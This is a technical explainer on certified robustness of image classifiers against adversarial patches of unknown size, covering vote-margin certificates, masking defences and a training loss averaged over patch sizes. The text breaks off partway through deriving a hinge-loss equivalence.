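# Certified robustness of neural networks against adversarial patches of unknown size

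## Adversarial patches, certificates and the problem of unknown size

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make an image classifier answer wrongly. The classifier, now almost always a neural network, assigns each image one label from a fixed list. A certified defence is a classifier, or a procedure wrapped around one, with a mathematical proof that no patch up to some size can change its answer on a given image. The proof assumes a maximum patch size, but the attacker chooses the actual size and has no reason to disclose it. How much this hurts the defender depends on where the size appears in the defence.

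The usual threat model (the list of things the attacker may do) is generous in everything except area. The attacker chooses one contiguous region, normally a square, and may put it anywhere, including on top of the object. Inside the region any legal pixel value will do. Outside it nothing changes. If x is the original image, P a grid with ones inside the region and zeros elsewhere, and z any image at all, then the patched image is

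x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker also knows the network's weights and every detail of the defence, which researchers call a white-box attack, and can design a fresh patch for each image. Patch size, written p, means the side of the square in pixels, or height and width for a rectangle. On the 224×224 inputs common for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 32×32 patch covers 2% of the image. On the 32×32 pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 5×5 patch covers 2.4%.

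Letting the attacker change any pixel inside the patch and none outside it models a sticker. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, point out that an attacker can print a pattern and put it up in the street, where it reaches any camera facing it. The same print works against every car that shares the perception software, so the attacker doesn't need access to an individual vehicle. Real stickers are less reliable than digital ones. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of patch under varying light, angle and distance. They found that the detector's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*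 (2024), a study of commercial systems, reports 100% success against certain functions but much lower success overall. Distance also changes the patch's size in the image. A sticker of fixed physical width covers more pixels as a car drives towards it, so even a defender who had measured the sticker would not know p.

### Why testing against known attacks was not enough

Early defences tried to find the patch and clean it up. Local gradient smoothing, for example, dims regions where pixel values change sharply, as they do inside adversarial patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) first reproduced the method's good results on ImageNet, where the defended classifier kept 78% accuracy against a standard attack with 42×42 patches (2% of the image). When the attack took the smoothing step into account while optimising the patch, accuracy fell to 14%, and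 to 3% with 60×60 patches. An attack adapted to a second defence, digital watermarking, reduced accuracy from 56% to 13% with 42×42 patches. These attacks could place patches only in the corners of the image, so they were considerably weaker than the threat model above allows.

Newer defences have done better, though not conclusively. Zheng and colleagues tailored attacks to each of a set of recent defences for object detectors and found that many failed. One that held up, PAD, uses a large segmentation model that is hard to optimise against with current tools. In the same benchmark, PAD and another uncertified defence, NutNet, scored above 80% average precision against one attack, while the certified defence ObjectSeeker scored around 70%. A defender who expected only that attack should prefer the uncertified methods; the reason to use certified ones is that attackers may try something new.

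### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that no patch in a stated set of sizes, shapes and positions can change the defended model's correct answer on one labelled image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a stated patch size. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly when there is no attack.

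There are too many possible patches to test individually, so certification methods bound the effect a patch can have. Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. For each patch position, they let the covered pixels take any legal values, computed the range of every later value in the network, and checked that the true class still scored highest in the worst case. Later methods count how many votes from local regions of the image a patch can affect, or cover the patch with masks.

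Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker, because the bound can be loose and a certificate can fail even when no attack exists. Accuracy under any actual attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. For 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10 (0.4% of the image), Chiang and colleagues report 48.6% clean accuracy, 45.2% under attack and 41.6% certified. Accuracy against the best possible attacker therefore lies between 41.6% and 45.2%, subject to sampling error because they ran the attack on only 400 images.

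Certified accuracy is also a statistic about a labelled test set, so it does not guarantee the prediction for a particular new image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a masking defence, reports 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image. This means that on 62.1% of the test images, no patch allowed by the threat model can cause a misclassification. A picture arriving from a camera has no label to check against and may already carry a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does issue certificates for such inputs, assuming that each is either clean or patched within the stated bound. The certificate guarantees that the returned label is the one the clean image would have received, though that label may be wrong. Guaranteeing a certificate for patched inputs is much harder than certifying accuracy on a test set.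 With 16×16 patches on ImageNet (0.5% of the image), *MRCert* reports an ordinary certified accuracy of 57.8%, but for 38.7% of images every patched version is also guaranteed a certificate. With 32×32 patches, the two figures are 39.5% and 15.6%.

Everything so far concerns certified recovery, in which the defended model must return the right label whatever the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, which allows the system to answer wrongly on a patched image as long as it raises an alarm. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can then trigger the alarm on every image, which makes the defence useless for a car with no human driver to take over. But alarms may be enough at a checkpoint where a guard is standing by.

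Certified accuracy for detection is not comparable with certified accuracy for recovery. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection defence, HiCert, that certifies 82.0% of ImageNet images against 32×32 patches in one of its stricter settings, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. In that setting, HiCert also raises an alarm on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. The definition of certified detection permits this, because no attack can go undetected on an image that always triggers the alarm. From here on, "certificate" means a recovery certificate unless otherwise stated.

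### Nested patches and the certified-accuracy curve

For a fixed defended model, a proof of robustness against 6×6 patches also covers 5×5 patches. An attacker with a 6×6 patch can reproduce any 5×5 attack by placing the larger square over the smaller one and leaving the extra pixels unchanged, so every image reachable with a 5×5 patch is also reachable with a 6×6 patch.

The same reasoning covers any shape that fits inside the certified square, as Chiang and colleagues note, but not every shape of the same area. A line of 25 pixels, for example, does not fit in a 5×5 square. When they certified a model trained on 5×5 squares against such lines, certified accuracy dropped from 59.7% to 32.4% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but only from 30.3% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10. Robustness may well carry over to other shapes, but this has to be checked.

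Because the sets are nested, each certified image has a largest certified size, and the certificate holds for every size up to it. Suppose two models, A and B, classify five 32×32 images as follows.

| Image | Right answer without a patch? | Largest certified size, model A | Largest certified size, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes, both models | 9 | 5 |
| Truck | yes, both models | 6 | 5 |
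| Ship | yes, both models | 4 | 5 |
| Frog | yes, both models | none | none |
| Deer | no, neither model | none | none |

Models A and B both have a clean accuracy of 80%. Model A's certified accuracy at size p is the share of images whose largest certified size is at least p. This share is 60% for sizes 1 to 4 (up to 1.6% of the image), 40% for sizes 5 and 6 (up to 3.5%), 20% for sizes 7 to 9 (up to 7.9%) and zero from size 10 upwards. The certified-accuracy curve plots this share against p and can only stay level or fall as p increases. Model B's certified accuracy is 60% up to size 5 and zero for larger sizes.

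Which model is better depends on the patch size, and a result reported at a single size doesn't show this. At 5×5, a common size for reporting results on CIFAR-10, B certifies 60% of the images and A certifies 40%. At 6×6, A still certifies 40%, but B certifies none. A defender who thinks every size from 1 to 10 is equally likely can average each model's curve over those sizes, which gives 38% for A and 30% for B. Each average is the sum of the model's largest certified sizes, 19 for A and 15 for B, divided by 50 (five images times ten sizes).

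Published curves of certified accuracy against patch size need care for the same reason, since each point may come from a different defended model. Xiang and colleagues report that derandomized smoothing, an older vote-based defence, has certified accuracy on ImageNet of 17.7%, 14.0% and 11.2% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. All three figures come from one model, with clean accuracy of 44.4%. Their own PatchCleanser does far better, at 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0%, but it uses a different set of masks for each patch size, so its clean accuracy also shifts slightly, from 84.1% to 83.9% to 83.8%. PatchCleanser's three figures therefore describe three defended models, and a defender has to choose one to deploy.

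### Where patch size enters

Size can enter a certified defence in the training loss, in the procedure that runs on each input, or in the certification check.

A training loss aimed at certification has to reflect how large a patch the network should withstand. Chiang and colleagues trained separate networks for separate patch sizes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 48.6% for networks trained against 2×2 patches and 33.9% for networks trained against 5×5 patches. Metzen and Yatsura avoided committing to one size before training by including a prior over patch sizes in the loss. They then certified the same network at many sizes without retraining it.

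A masking defence processes each image using a patch size that the defender has assumed in advance. PatchCleanser, for example, blanks out parts of the image in turn, using masks chosen for that size. Its guarantee holds only if at least one mask hides the whole patch.

The analyst runs the certification check on labelled test images. For a vote-based defence, this means calculating whether the true class's lead in votes is larger than a patch of size p could overturn. The analyst can repeat the check for p = 1, 2, 3 and so on without changing the deployed model.

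Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that the leading certified defences all need to know the patch size, which they call unrealistic. This is a serious objection to masking. It seems to me much weaker against derandomized smoothing, where they point to the patch size p in the certification formula, because the classifier returns its label without using p. An analyst who doesn't know the attacker's p can still compute the whole curve of certified accuracy against p, but doesn't know which point on it applies.

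The harm from a wrong guess about patch size depends on where the guess is used. In training, it reduces accuracy. A network trained for patches larger than any it encounters loses clean accuracy without any benefit, and one trained for patches that are too small will probably pass the check on fewer images at the larger sizes. Its certificates are still valid, because the check makes no assumption about how the network was trained.

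Underestimating the patch size in the inference procedure is worse. If the patch is too large for any of the masks to hide, every masked copy of the image may still contain some of the attacker's pixels, and the proof fails. The certification algorithm of Xiang and colleagues therefore starts by checking whether the masks cover all the allowed patches, and rejects every image if they do not. As a result, the certified accuracy of a masking defence with fixed masks drops straight to zero beyond the largest patch they cover, however robust the underlying classifier may be. Overestimating the patch size avoids this drop but lowers certified accuracy. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 62.1% when it is set up for patches covering 2% of the image, and 46.1% when it is set up for 64×64 patches, which cover 8%.

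## Certifying an image from the margin between local votes

A vote-based defence uses a network to score many small parts of the image separately, then turns the scores into votes for classes. The class with the most votes wins. A patch can change only the votes from the parts it touches, so a large enough lead certifies that the patch cannot change the winning class.

### Why each vote is a yes or a no

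Each voting position gives every class a local vote of 1 or 0. These votes depend only on the position's receptive field, the part of the input image that can influence them. A position may vote for several classes or for none. For example, a region of plain sky could reasonably support both "airplane" and "bird". The vote margin V is the true class's vote total minus the highest total of any other class.

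In an ordinary network, even a small patch can affect most local features. Each local feature in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, depends on a region of 483×483 pixels, called its receptive field (*PatchGuard*, 2020). This is larger than a whole 224×224 image. Shrinking the receptive fields limits how many features a patch can reach.

Limiting how many positions a patch can affect is not enough if the local scores can be any number. Suppose that 1,000 positions each favour "dog" by one point and the classifier adds up the scores. An attacker who controls a single position can change the result by making it favour "cat" by 2,000 points. *PatchGuard* shows that real attacks exploit this weakness, with patches that produce extremely large scores for the wrong class. With yes-or-no votes, an attacker can at most remove one vote from the true class and add one to a rival at each position,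 which reduces the lead by two.

### Two ways to get local votes

Derandomized smoothing (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*) takes votes from cropped copies of the image. Each copy keeps one s×s block of pixels and replaces the rest with a "null" value that no real pixel can have. A network classifies each copy and votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold. There is one copy for every possible block position, and blocks that run off one edge continue at the opposite edge, so a patch touches the same number of blocks wherever it is. Any network can serve as the base classifier, because the cropping limits which pixels each vote depends on.

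The method's name refers to an earlier defence that kept a few randomly chosen pixels and estimated the vote shares from samples. Scattered pixels work poorly against patches because they are more likely than a block to include part of one. On an 8×8 image, four random pixels include part of a given 3×3 patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a random 2×2 block. Blocks are also few enough to try them all, so the vote count is exact and the certificate doesn't depend on random sampling.

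Trying every block position is slow because a 32×32 image has 1,024 of them, and each requires a pass through the network. Levine and Feizi also tested a faster version that keeps a full-height column of width s, which needs only 32 passes.

BagCert, Metzen and Yatsura's defence, computes all its votes in a single pass over the whole image. It uses a residual network with most of the 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions, which don't combine a pixel with its neighbours. A 7×7 receptive field allows three 3×3 stages, because the first covers three pixels across and each of the others adds two. On CIFAR-10 the output is a 32×32 grid of voting positions, one per pixel. On ImageNet two of the stages skip every other position, so a 224×224 image gives a 56×56 grid.

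The last layer is a step function that outputs 1 if the score is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm needs a nonzero slope, but a step function is flat almost everywhere, so Metzen and Yatsura substitute the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, during training. They also tried using the sigmoid itself as the last layer, but four of five training runs became unstable and fell to chance-level accuracy. A softmax, which forces the votes at each position to add up to one, trained reliably but performed worse. They suspect the constraint is too strict for small, ambiguous regions.

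The single pass saves a lot of time. On one GPU, BagCert certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for derandomized smoothing with blocks. The column version took only 28 seconds, but it has a serious weakness against wide patches.

### The simple condition: V > 2A

Let A be the largest number of voting positions whose receptive fields a patch can touch from a single location. An image has a certificate if V > 2A.

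The proof starts from the clean image, where the true class leads every other class by at least V votes. Wherever the patch is, it touches at most A positions, and each of these can reduce the lead by at most two. All other votes stay the same because nothing in their receptive fields has changed. After the attack, the true class therefore leads every other class by at least V − 2A votes, which is greater than zero, so it still wins.

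The proof does not depend on the network's weights or the contents of the patch. Levine and Feizi use this condition to certify images, except that they also accept V = 2A when their tie-breaking rule would favour the winning class.

Calculating A is a matter of geometry. With one voting position per pixel and an r×r receptive field, a p×p patch touches p + r − 1 rows of positions and as many columns, so

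A = (p + r − 1)².

The same formula gives the number of r×r blocks that a patch touches in derandomized smoothing.

A 7×7 receptive field extends three pixels in each direction from its centre. In a 32×32 image, a 5×5 patch (2.4% of the image) therefore affects its own 25 positions and a border three positions wide, making 11×11 = 121 of the 1,024 positions. The vote margin must exceed 2 × 121 = 242 to certify the image against this patch. An 11×11 patch (11.8% of the image) affects 17×17 = 289 positions and could reduce the margin by at most 578, so the certificate holds for an image with V = 600. A 12×12 patch affects 324 positions and could reduce the margin by 648, so the simple condition fails, and 11×11 is the largest size it certifies for this image.

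With this receptive field, no image can be certified against patches larger than 16×16, however the network is trained. V cannot exceed 1,024, so a certificate requires A to be below 512, half of all positions. A 16×16 patch (25% of the image) affects 484 positions, and a 17×17 patch affects 529.

Larger receptive fields reduce the maximum patch size that can be certified, but they base each vote on more of the image. A 5×5 patch affects 289 positions with a 13×13 receptive field, compared with 121 with a 7×7 field. Levine and Feizi tested different block sizes against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. Blocks of 5×5 pixels gave 58.5% clean and 38.0% certified accuracy, while 12×12 blocks gave 86.4% and 55.7%. Blocks of 18×18, the largest that allow a certificate for this patch size, raised clean accuracy to 93.6% but cut certified accuracy to 34.1%.

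### The sharper condition: checking every location

The simple condition subtracts two votes for every affected position, which is often too many, because the attacker cannot remove a vote the true class did not have there or add one the rival already had.

Metzen and Yatsura therefore look at the actual votes. For each possible patch location, they set every vote for the true class in the affected region to 0 and every vote for the other classes to 1, then recount with the remaining votes unchanged. If the true class still leads in every recount, the image is certified.

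An attack changes no votes outside the affected region. At each position inside it, the true class gets at least zero votes and a rival gets at most one. The true class's lead after any attack is therefore at least as large as its lead in the recount.

For a given rival, let d be the true class's vote minus the rival's vote at one position, so that d is 1, 0 or −1. The recount sets d to −1 throughout the affected region, which lowers the lead by d + 1 at each position there. This deduction is two votes where only the true class had a vote, one where the two classes were tied, and none where only the rival had a vote. Because the deduction is at most two per position, every image that passes the simple condition also passes the sharper one, but some images pass only the sharper one.

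Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional image and two classes. The attacker can place a patch at only one location, where it affects three voting positions. The true class leads by 5 votes overall. The simple condition requires a lead of more than 2 × 3 = 6, so it fails. But only 1 vote of that lead comes from the three affected positions, and the other 4 come from positions the patch cannot reach. Even if the attacker turns all three affected votes to the other class, the true class still wins by 4 − 3 = 1 vote, so the image is certified.

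Checking every location sounds expensive. A 5×5 patch has 28×28 = 784 possible locations on a 32×32 image, and on CIFAR-10 there are nine rivals to check at each. But the affected regions are rectangles, so a summed-area table makes the sums cheap. Each entry T(i, j) holds the total of d over the rectangle from the top-left corner of the grid to row i and column j. The total over rows a to b and columns u to v is then

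T(b, v) − T(a − 1, v) − T(b, u − 1) + T(a − 1, u − 1),

with T equal to zero outside the grid. This takes four look-ups however large the region is. The analyst subtracts the result from the true class's overall lead over that rival and checks that the remainder exceeds the number of affected positions. On the same trained models, the sharper condition raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points with no noticeable increase in certification time. For irregular patches the affected region may not be a rectangle, and with very many locations to check the simple condition becomes the practical choice, since it needs only the largest A.

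In the example with V = 600, the sharper condition might also certify 12×12 patches. Such a patch affects 324 positions in the middle of the image, so the true class's lead outside them must be at least 325. Against the closest rival, its lead inside them can therefore be at most 275. If the true class won nearly all of those positions outright, the check would fail as before.

Even the sharper condition is pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker controls the vote at every position the patch touches. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own models, patches usually flipped votes in the middle of the affected region, but votes near its boundary, where receptive fields barely overlap the patch, were much harder to flip.

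### Patches with the same area but different shapes

The number of affected positions depends on a patch's shape as well as its area. A patch h pixels high and w wide affects A = (h + r − 1)(w + r − 1) positions. A long, thin patch has more border for its area, so it touches more receptive fields. The table compares patches of 24 pixels (2.3% of a 32×32 image) under the simple condition, first with 7×7 receptive fields and then with columns four pixels wide, the width that Levine and Feizi found best on CIFAR-10.

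| Patch (height × width) | Affected positions out of 1,024 | Margin must exceed | Affected columns out of 32 | Margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×4 | 120 | 240 | 7 | 14 |
| 24×1 | 210 | 420 | 4 | 8 |
| 12×2 | 144 | 288 | 5 | 10 |
| 2×12 | 144 | 288 | 15 | 30 |
| 1×24 | 210 | 420 | 27 | 54 |

With square receptive fields, A is the same for tall and wide patches, so a 24×1 strip gives 210 in either orientation. This is much higher than the 120 for a 6×4 patch, but a clear majority can still be large enough to certify the image.

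With columns, only the patch's width matters, because each column runs the full height of the image. A patch of width w touches w + s − 1 columns. The tall 24×1 strip affects four columns, but the same strip lying flat affects 27. Certifying against the flat strip would require a margin above 54, which is impossible with only 32 votes. Even the 2×12 patch requires a margin of at least 31. The sharper condition doesn't help with the flat strip either, because the strip leaves only five columns unaffected.

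Metzen and Yatsura confirmed this in experiments, where both wide patches reduced the certified accuracy of column smoothing to nearly zero. They argue that attackers have no reason to prefer squares, so they don't count column smoothing as a general defence against patches. Using rows would make tall patches the weakness instead. Levine and Feizi's certificates are valid, but they claim them only for square patches, for which columns worked slightly better than blocks on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the size of the patch is unlikely to know its shape.

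### One count of votes gives the largest certified size

Patch size enters only in the final check, so the analyst can run the network once per image, or once per crop, and then compute the largest certified size. For square patches under the simple condition, this size is p = k − r + 1, where k is the largest whole number for which 2k² < V. If p is below 1, no size is certified. With V = 600 and r = 7, k is 17 and p is 11. For the sharper condition, the analyst repeats the recount for p = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the condition fails.

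Training could still favour some patch sizes, but Levine and Feizi found that the best column width did not seem to depend on patch size. They concluded that one trained model could defend against a broad range of patches.

Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the same voting rule and the simple condition but changed the base classifier to a vision transformer, which divides the image into tiles and can skip those that the cropping has blanked out. Classifying 1,024 ImageNet images by column votes took 14 seconds with a small transformer, compared with about 150 seconds for a ResNet-50.

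They saved more time by using only every tenth column, which cut a larger transformer's time from 31.5 to 3.2 seconds but made the certificate coarser. With all columns, the larger model certified 43.8% of images for patches covering 1% of the image and 38.3% for patches covering 2%. With every tenth column, it certified 36.9% at both sizes. These two results are probably equal because patches of 23×23 and 32×32 pixels both touch about five of the widely spaced columns, so the certification check gives the same result for both.

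Unlike other vote-based defences, PatchGuard has an inference procedure that depends on patch size. Before the final count, it masks the group of local scores that most suspiciously favours a class, and the defender must choose the mask's size in advance. Salman and colleagues note that PatchGuard gives no guarantee against patches even slightly larger than the mask was built for. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the same column-voting transformer with and without PatchGuard's mask on ImageNet. For 32×32 patches, masking raised certified accuracy modestly, from 41.0% to 43.5%, and lowered clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. A defender who is unsure of the patch size would probably do better without the mask.

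Vote margins can also certify an unlabelled image that may already carry a patch. If the class with the most votes has a margin above 2A, no single patch could change the label, including one that restores the original pixels, so the clean image must receive the same label. Zhou and colleagues prove in their work on MRCert that the earlier masking defences cannot give this guarantee for an image on which a patch has fooled the underlying classifier.

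The check may fail on a patched image because the patch may have reduced the margin. It is guaranteed to succeed if the clean margin exceeds 4A, because an attack can remove at most 2A, leaving more than 2A. For the image with V = 600, this guarantee covers patches up to 6×6 (3.5% of the image), which affect 144 positions. So even if an image resists patches up to 11×11, it may be possible to certify its label after an attack only when the patch is much smaller.

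### Combining several voters

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combines three derandomized-smoothing classifiers, which use rows, columns and blocks respectively, and returns the majority label. If two of the three have certificates for the same label, the combined answer is safe, but this test misses many safe cases.

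Suppose all three classifiers return "dog". A patch on the left of the image could make the column classifier return "cat", and a patch on the right could make the block classifier return "truck", so neither classifier has a certificate on its own. But the attacker has only one patch, and no single location lets it change both votes, so "dog" always keeps at least two of the three.

The method, MajorCert, looks for such cases by listing, for each patch location, the labels that each classifier could return after an attack, using the same worst-case counts as the sharper condition. It then tries every combination of those labels and certifies the image if the original answer wins every combination at every location. If a single location allowed both changes above, the combination "dog", "cat", "truck" would be a three-way tie, and the certificate could fail.

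The gain in certified accuracy is small. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, MajorCert certified 57.8% of images, compared with 57.1% for the best single derandomized-smoothing classifier in the same study. Clean accuracy rose more, from 84.2% to 88.1%. But MajorCert needs 1,024 block crops of each 32×32 image, as well as 32 rows and 32 columns.

### Certifying a shortlist of labels

Some applications show several answers. A shop, for example, may suggest several products that match a customer's photograph. In such cases it may be enough to prove that the true label stays among the top k. If each crop casts a single vote, comparing the true class with one rival at a time, as the sharper condition does, is too conservative for this, because an attacker who gives a vote to one rival cannot also give it to another.

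CostCert, the method of Zhou and colleagues, accounts for the attacker having to divide the captured votes among rivals. In their example, 9 of 17 crops vote for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". A patch can touch three crops, all of them votes for "panda", which leaves "panda" with 6 votes that the attacker cannot alter. Either rival could reach 7 by receiving all three captured votes, so a method that checks rivals one at a time cannot rule out "panda" falling to third place. But "dog" and "cat" would each need two extra votes just to draw level with "panda", and the attacker has only three in total, so "panda" stays in the top two.

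CostCert finds the k rivals that need the fewest extra votes to catch the true class and adds up those votes. If the total exceeds the number of votes a patch can control at any location, the patch cannot push the true label out of the top k. This argument would not carry over directly to BagCert, or to derandomized smoothing with a score threshold, because in those methods one position can vote for several classes, so an attacker could help every rival at once.

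For k = 1, only one rival label matters, and CostCert has no advantage over the pairwise check. On ImageNet, both certify 41.0% of images for 32×32 patches (2% of the image). CostCert does better with longer lists, certifying 66.4% of images for the top five labels, compared with 52.1% for the pairwise check.

The gap between CostCert and the pairwise check also grows with patch size. With columns 19 pixels wide on 224×224 images, a 96×96 patch (18% of the image) touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 columns. Because this is more than half, no image can have a certificate for its single best label. On 2,365 ImageNet images, all 224 columns vote correctly, but a patch could leave the true class with only 110 votes. Any one rival could receive 114, so the pairwise check can guarantee only that the true label is somewhere among all 1,000. The attacker would need 220 votes for two rivals to catch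 up but controls only 114, so CostCert proves that the true label stays in the top two on all of these images. Across ImageNet and two smaller datasets, CostCert certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against 96×96 patches when the list has five or ten labels.

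## Deriving a training loss from a uniform prior over patch sizes

A network passes the certification check only if training has given it wide enough margins. The training loss can be designed for a single patch size or, as in BagCert, averaged over a range of sizes. BagCert's average reduces to a loss function in use since 2001.

### Training for one size fixed in advance

Chiang and colleagues compute their worst-case ranges with interval bound propagation, which they also use in training. For a patch of known size and location, each pixel under the patch starts with the interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel starts with a zero-width interval at its actual value.

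The ranges then pass through the network layer by layer. If a layer computes Wx + b, and its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths h, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For example, if a unit computes 2p − 3q, where pixel p is under the patch and pixel q is fixed at 0.5, its output lies between −1.5 and 0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into the range from 0 to 0.5.

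The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the method doesn't track when two units depend on the same pixel. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −1 to 1.

At the last layer, the lowest possible score of the true class minus the highest possible score of a rival class k gives a guaranteed lead, m_k. Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation for each patch location and keep the smallest m_k for each rival. Their certificate loss is the usual cross-entropy loss with these worst-case leads in place of the ordinary ones:

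loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k)),

where the sum runs over all the rivals. The loss approaches zero as the guaranteed leads grow.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that a network trained on such loose bounds can adapt until the bounds become fairly tight. They studied attacks that change every pixel slightly. Interval bounds still underlie the best certified training methods for these attacks, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

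To keep training stable, Chiang and colleagues start with intervals of zero width and widen them gradually over the first 121 of 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10. They also bound the difference between two class scores directly, which gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately and subtracting.

The main difficulty is that a 5×5 patch has 784 possible locations, and each needs its own pass through the network. Chiang and colleagues therefore tried training on a few locations per image, chosen either at random or with the help of a second network. They trained this second network, a U-net, to predict the guaranteed lead for every location and class, and favoured locations where the predicted lead was small. Neither shortcut weakens the certificates, because the final check still covers every location.

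The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Each pair of percentages is clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Training locations per image | 2×2 patch (0.4% of image) | GPU-hours | 5×5 patch (2.4% of image) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer | all | 49.6%, 41.6% | 90 | 34.0%, 25.0% | 74 |
| 4-layer | 1 random | 53.2%, 32.4% | 0.6 | 42.7%, 11.0% | 0.6 |
| 4-layer | 10 random | 50.8%, 38.6% | 1.0 | 38.4%, 21.9% | 1.0 |
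| 4-layer | 10 guided | 53.0%, 39.8% | 4.0 | 36.1%, 23.0% | 3.9 |
| wide 5-layer | 20 random | 64.4%, 50.8% | 16 | 47.8%, 30.3% | 15 |
| wide 5-layer | 20 guided | 65.8%, 51.9% | 22 | 47.6%, 29.6% | 24 |

For the four-layer network, using every location gives the highest certified accuracy, but ten random locations come within about three percentage points in roughly a hundredth of the computing time. This saving matters more than the choice of locations because it makes the wide network practical to train, which would have taken almost 15 days with every location. Guided selection of locations helps the small network slightly, but random selection did a little better for the wide network with 5×5 patches.

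The wide network's clean accuracy falls from about 89%, apparently with ordinary training, to 47.8% in the most robust version for 5×5 patches. A defender could train one network on a mixture of patch sizes instead of a separate network for each size, but covering every size and location would need more passes.

### From a known affected area to a uniform prior

With voting, training for a mixture of patch sizes takes much less computation. A single pass gives the vote margin V, which determines every affected area A that satisfies the simple condition V > 2A. Metzen and Yatsura use this to average over sizes exactly, without placing any patches during training.

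Suppose first that the defender knows A. The loss that matches the simple condition is

ℓ(V, A) = 1 if V ≤ 2A, and 0 if V > 2A.

Its average over the test images is the share without a certificate, or one minus certified accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura instead treat A as unknown and take every value between 0 and some maximum R to be equally likely. The probability density is then 1/R, and the expected loss is

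L(V) = (1/R) ∫₀ᴿ ℓ(V, A) dA.

The function being integrated is 0 while A is below V/2 and 1 from there on. For a V between 0 and 2R, the part of the range where it equals 1 runs from V/2 to R and has length R − V/2. Dividing by R gives

L(V) = (R − V/2) / R = 1 − V/(2R).

If V is 2R or more, the image passes for essentially every area in the range, and the loss is 0. A single formula covers both cases:

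L(V) = 1 − min(V, 2R)/(2R).

L(V) is the probability that the image has no certificate for a patch whose size is drawn from the prior. Minimising its average over images is therefore equivalent to maximising certified accuracy averaged uniformly over affected areas from A = 0 to A = R. The prior is uniform in A, which grows with the square of the patch's width, so it is not uniform in p, although Metzen and Yatsura describe it as a uniform distribution of patch sizes.

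The derivation uses the simple condition, although BagCert's certificates normally come from the sharper one. The loss therefore counts votes regardless of their location. Two images with V = 300 get the same loss even if one's lead is spread evenly across the image and the other's is concentrated where a single patch could affect most of it.

### What happens when V is negative

V is negative when a rival class has more votes than the true class, so the classifier is already wrong without a patch. No affected area then passes the check, and the exact integral is 1 however negative V is. The published derivation evaluates the part of the range that passes as min(V/2, R), which is correct only when V is at least zero. Below zero, the formula stays linear in V, so the loss rises above 1.

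With R = 256, for example, the two versions give these values.

| Vote margin V | Affected areas that pass the simple condition | Exact integral | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | none | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | below 64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 384 | below 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 600 | all up to 256 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the published formula and the exact integral helps training. A network learns by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to its weights reduce the loss. Under the exact integral, the loss is flat around V = −128, so an image there contributes no gradient. Most images start training in this flat region. The published formula has the same slope below zero as above it, so a misclassified image still contributes a gradient toward more votes for the true class.

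It also remains an upper bound on the exact loss, so training cannot make it small while certification still fails. The drawback is that an image with V = −500, which has almost no chance of being certified, contributes as large a gradient as one with V = 10 that is close to its first certificate. The loss is still bounded, because V is never below −1,024 with 1,024 voting positions. For R = 256, the loss never exceeds 3.

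*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem for attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. It divides the certified error into images the model misclassifies and images it classifies correctly but not robustly. Its robustness loss applies only to correctly classified images, and a separate cross-entropy loss handles the misclassified ones, whereas BagCert uses a single linear loss for both.

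### Equivalence to a multiclass hinge loss

Let N be the number of voting positions and v = V/N the vote margin as a share of them. In practice Metzen and Yatsura minimise

−min(v, M), where M = 2R/N.

M is the training margin, the share of positions beyond which a larger lead earns no further reward. For any v and M, the larger of 0 and M − v equals M − min(v, M). So

max(0, M − v) = M + [−min(v, M)].

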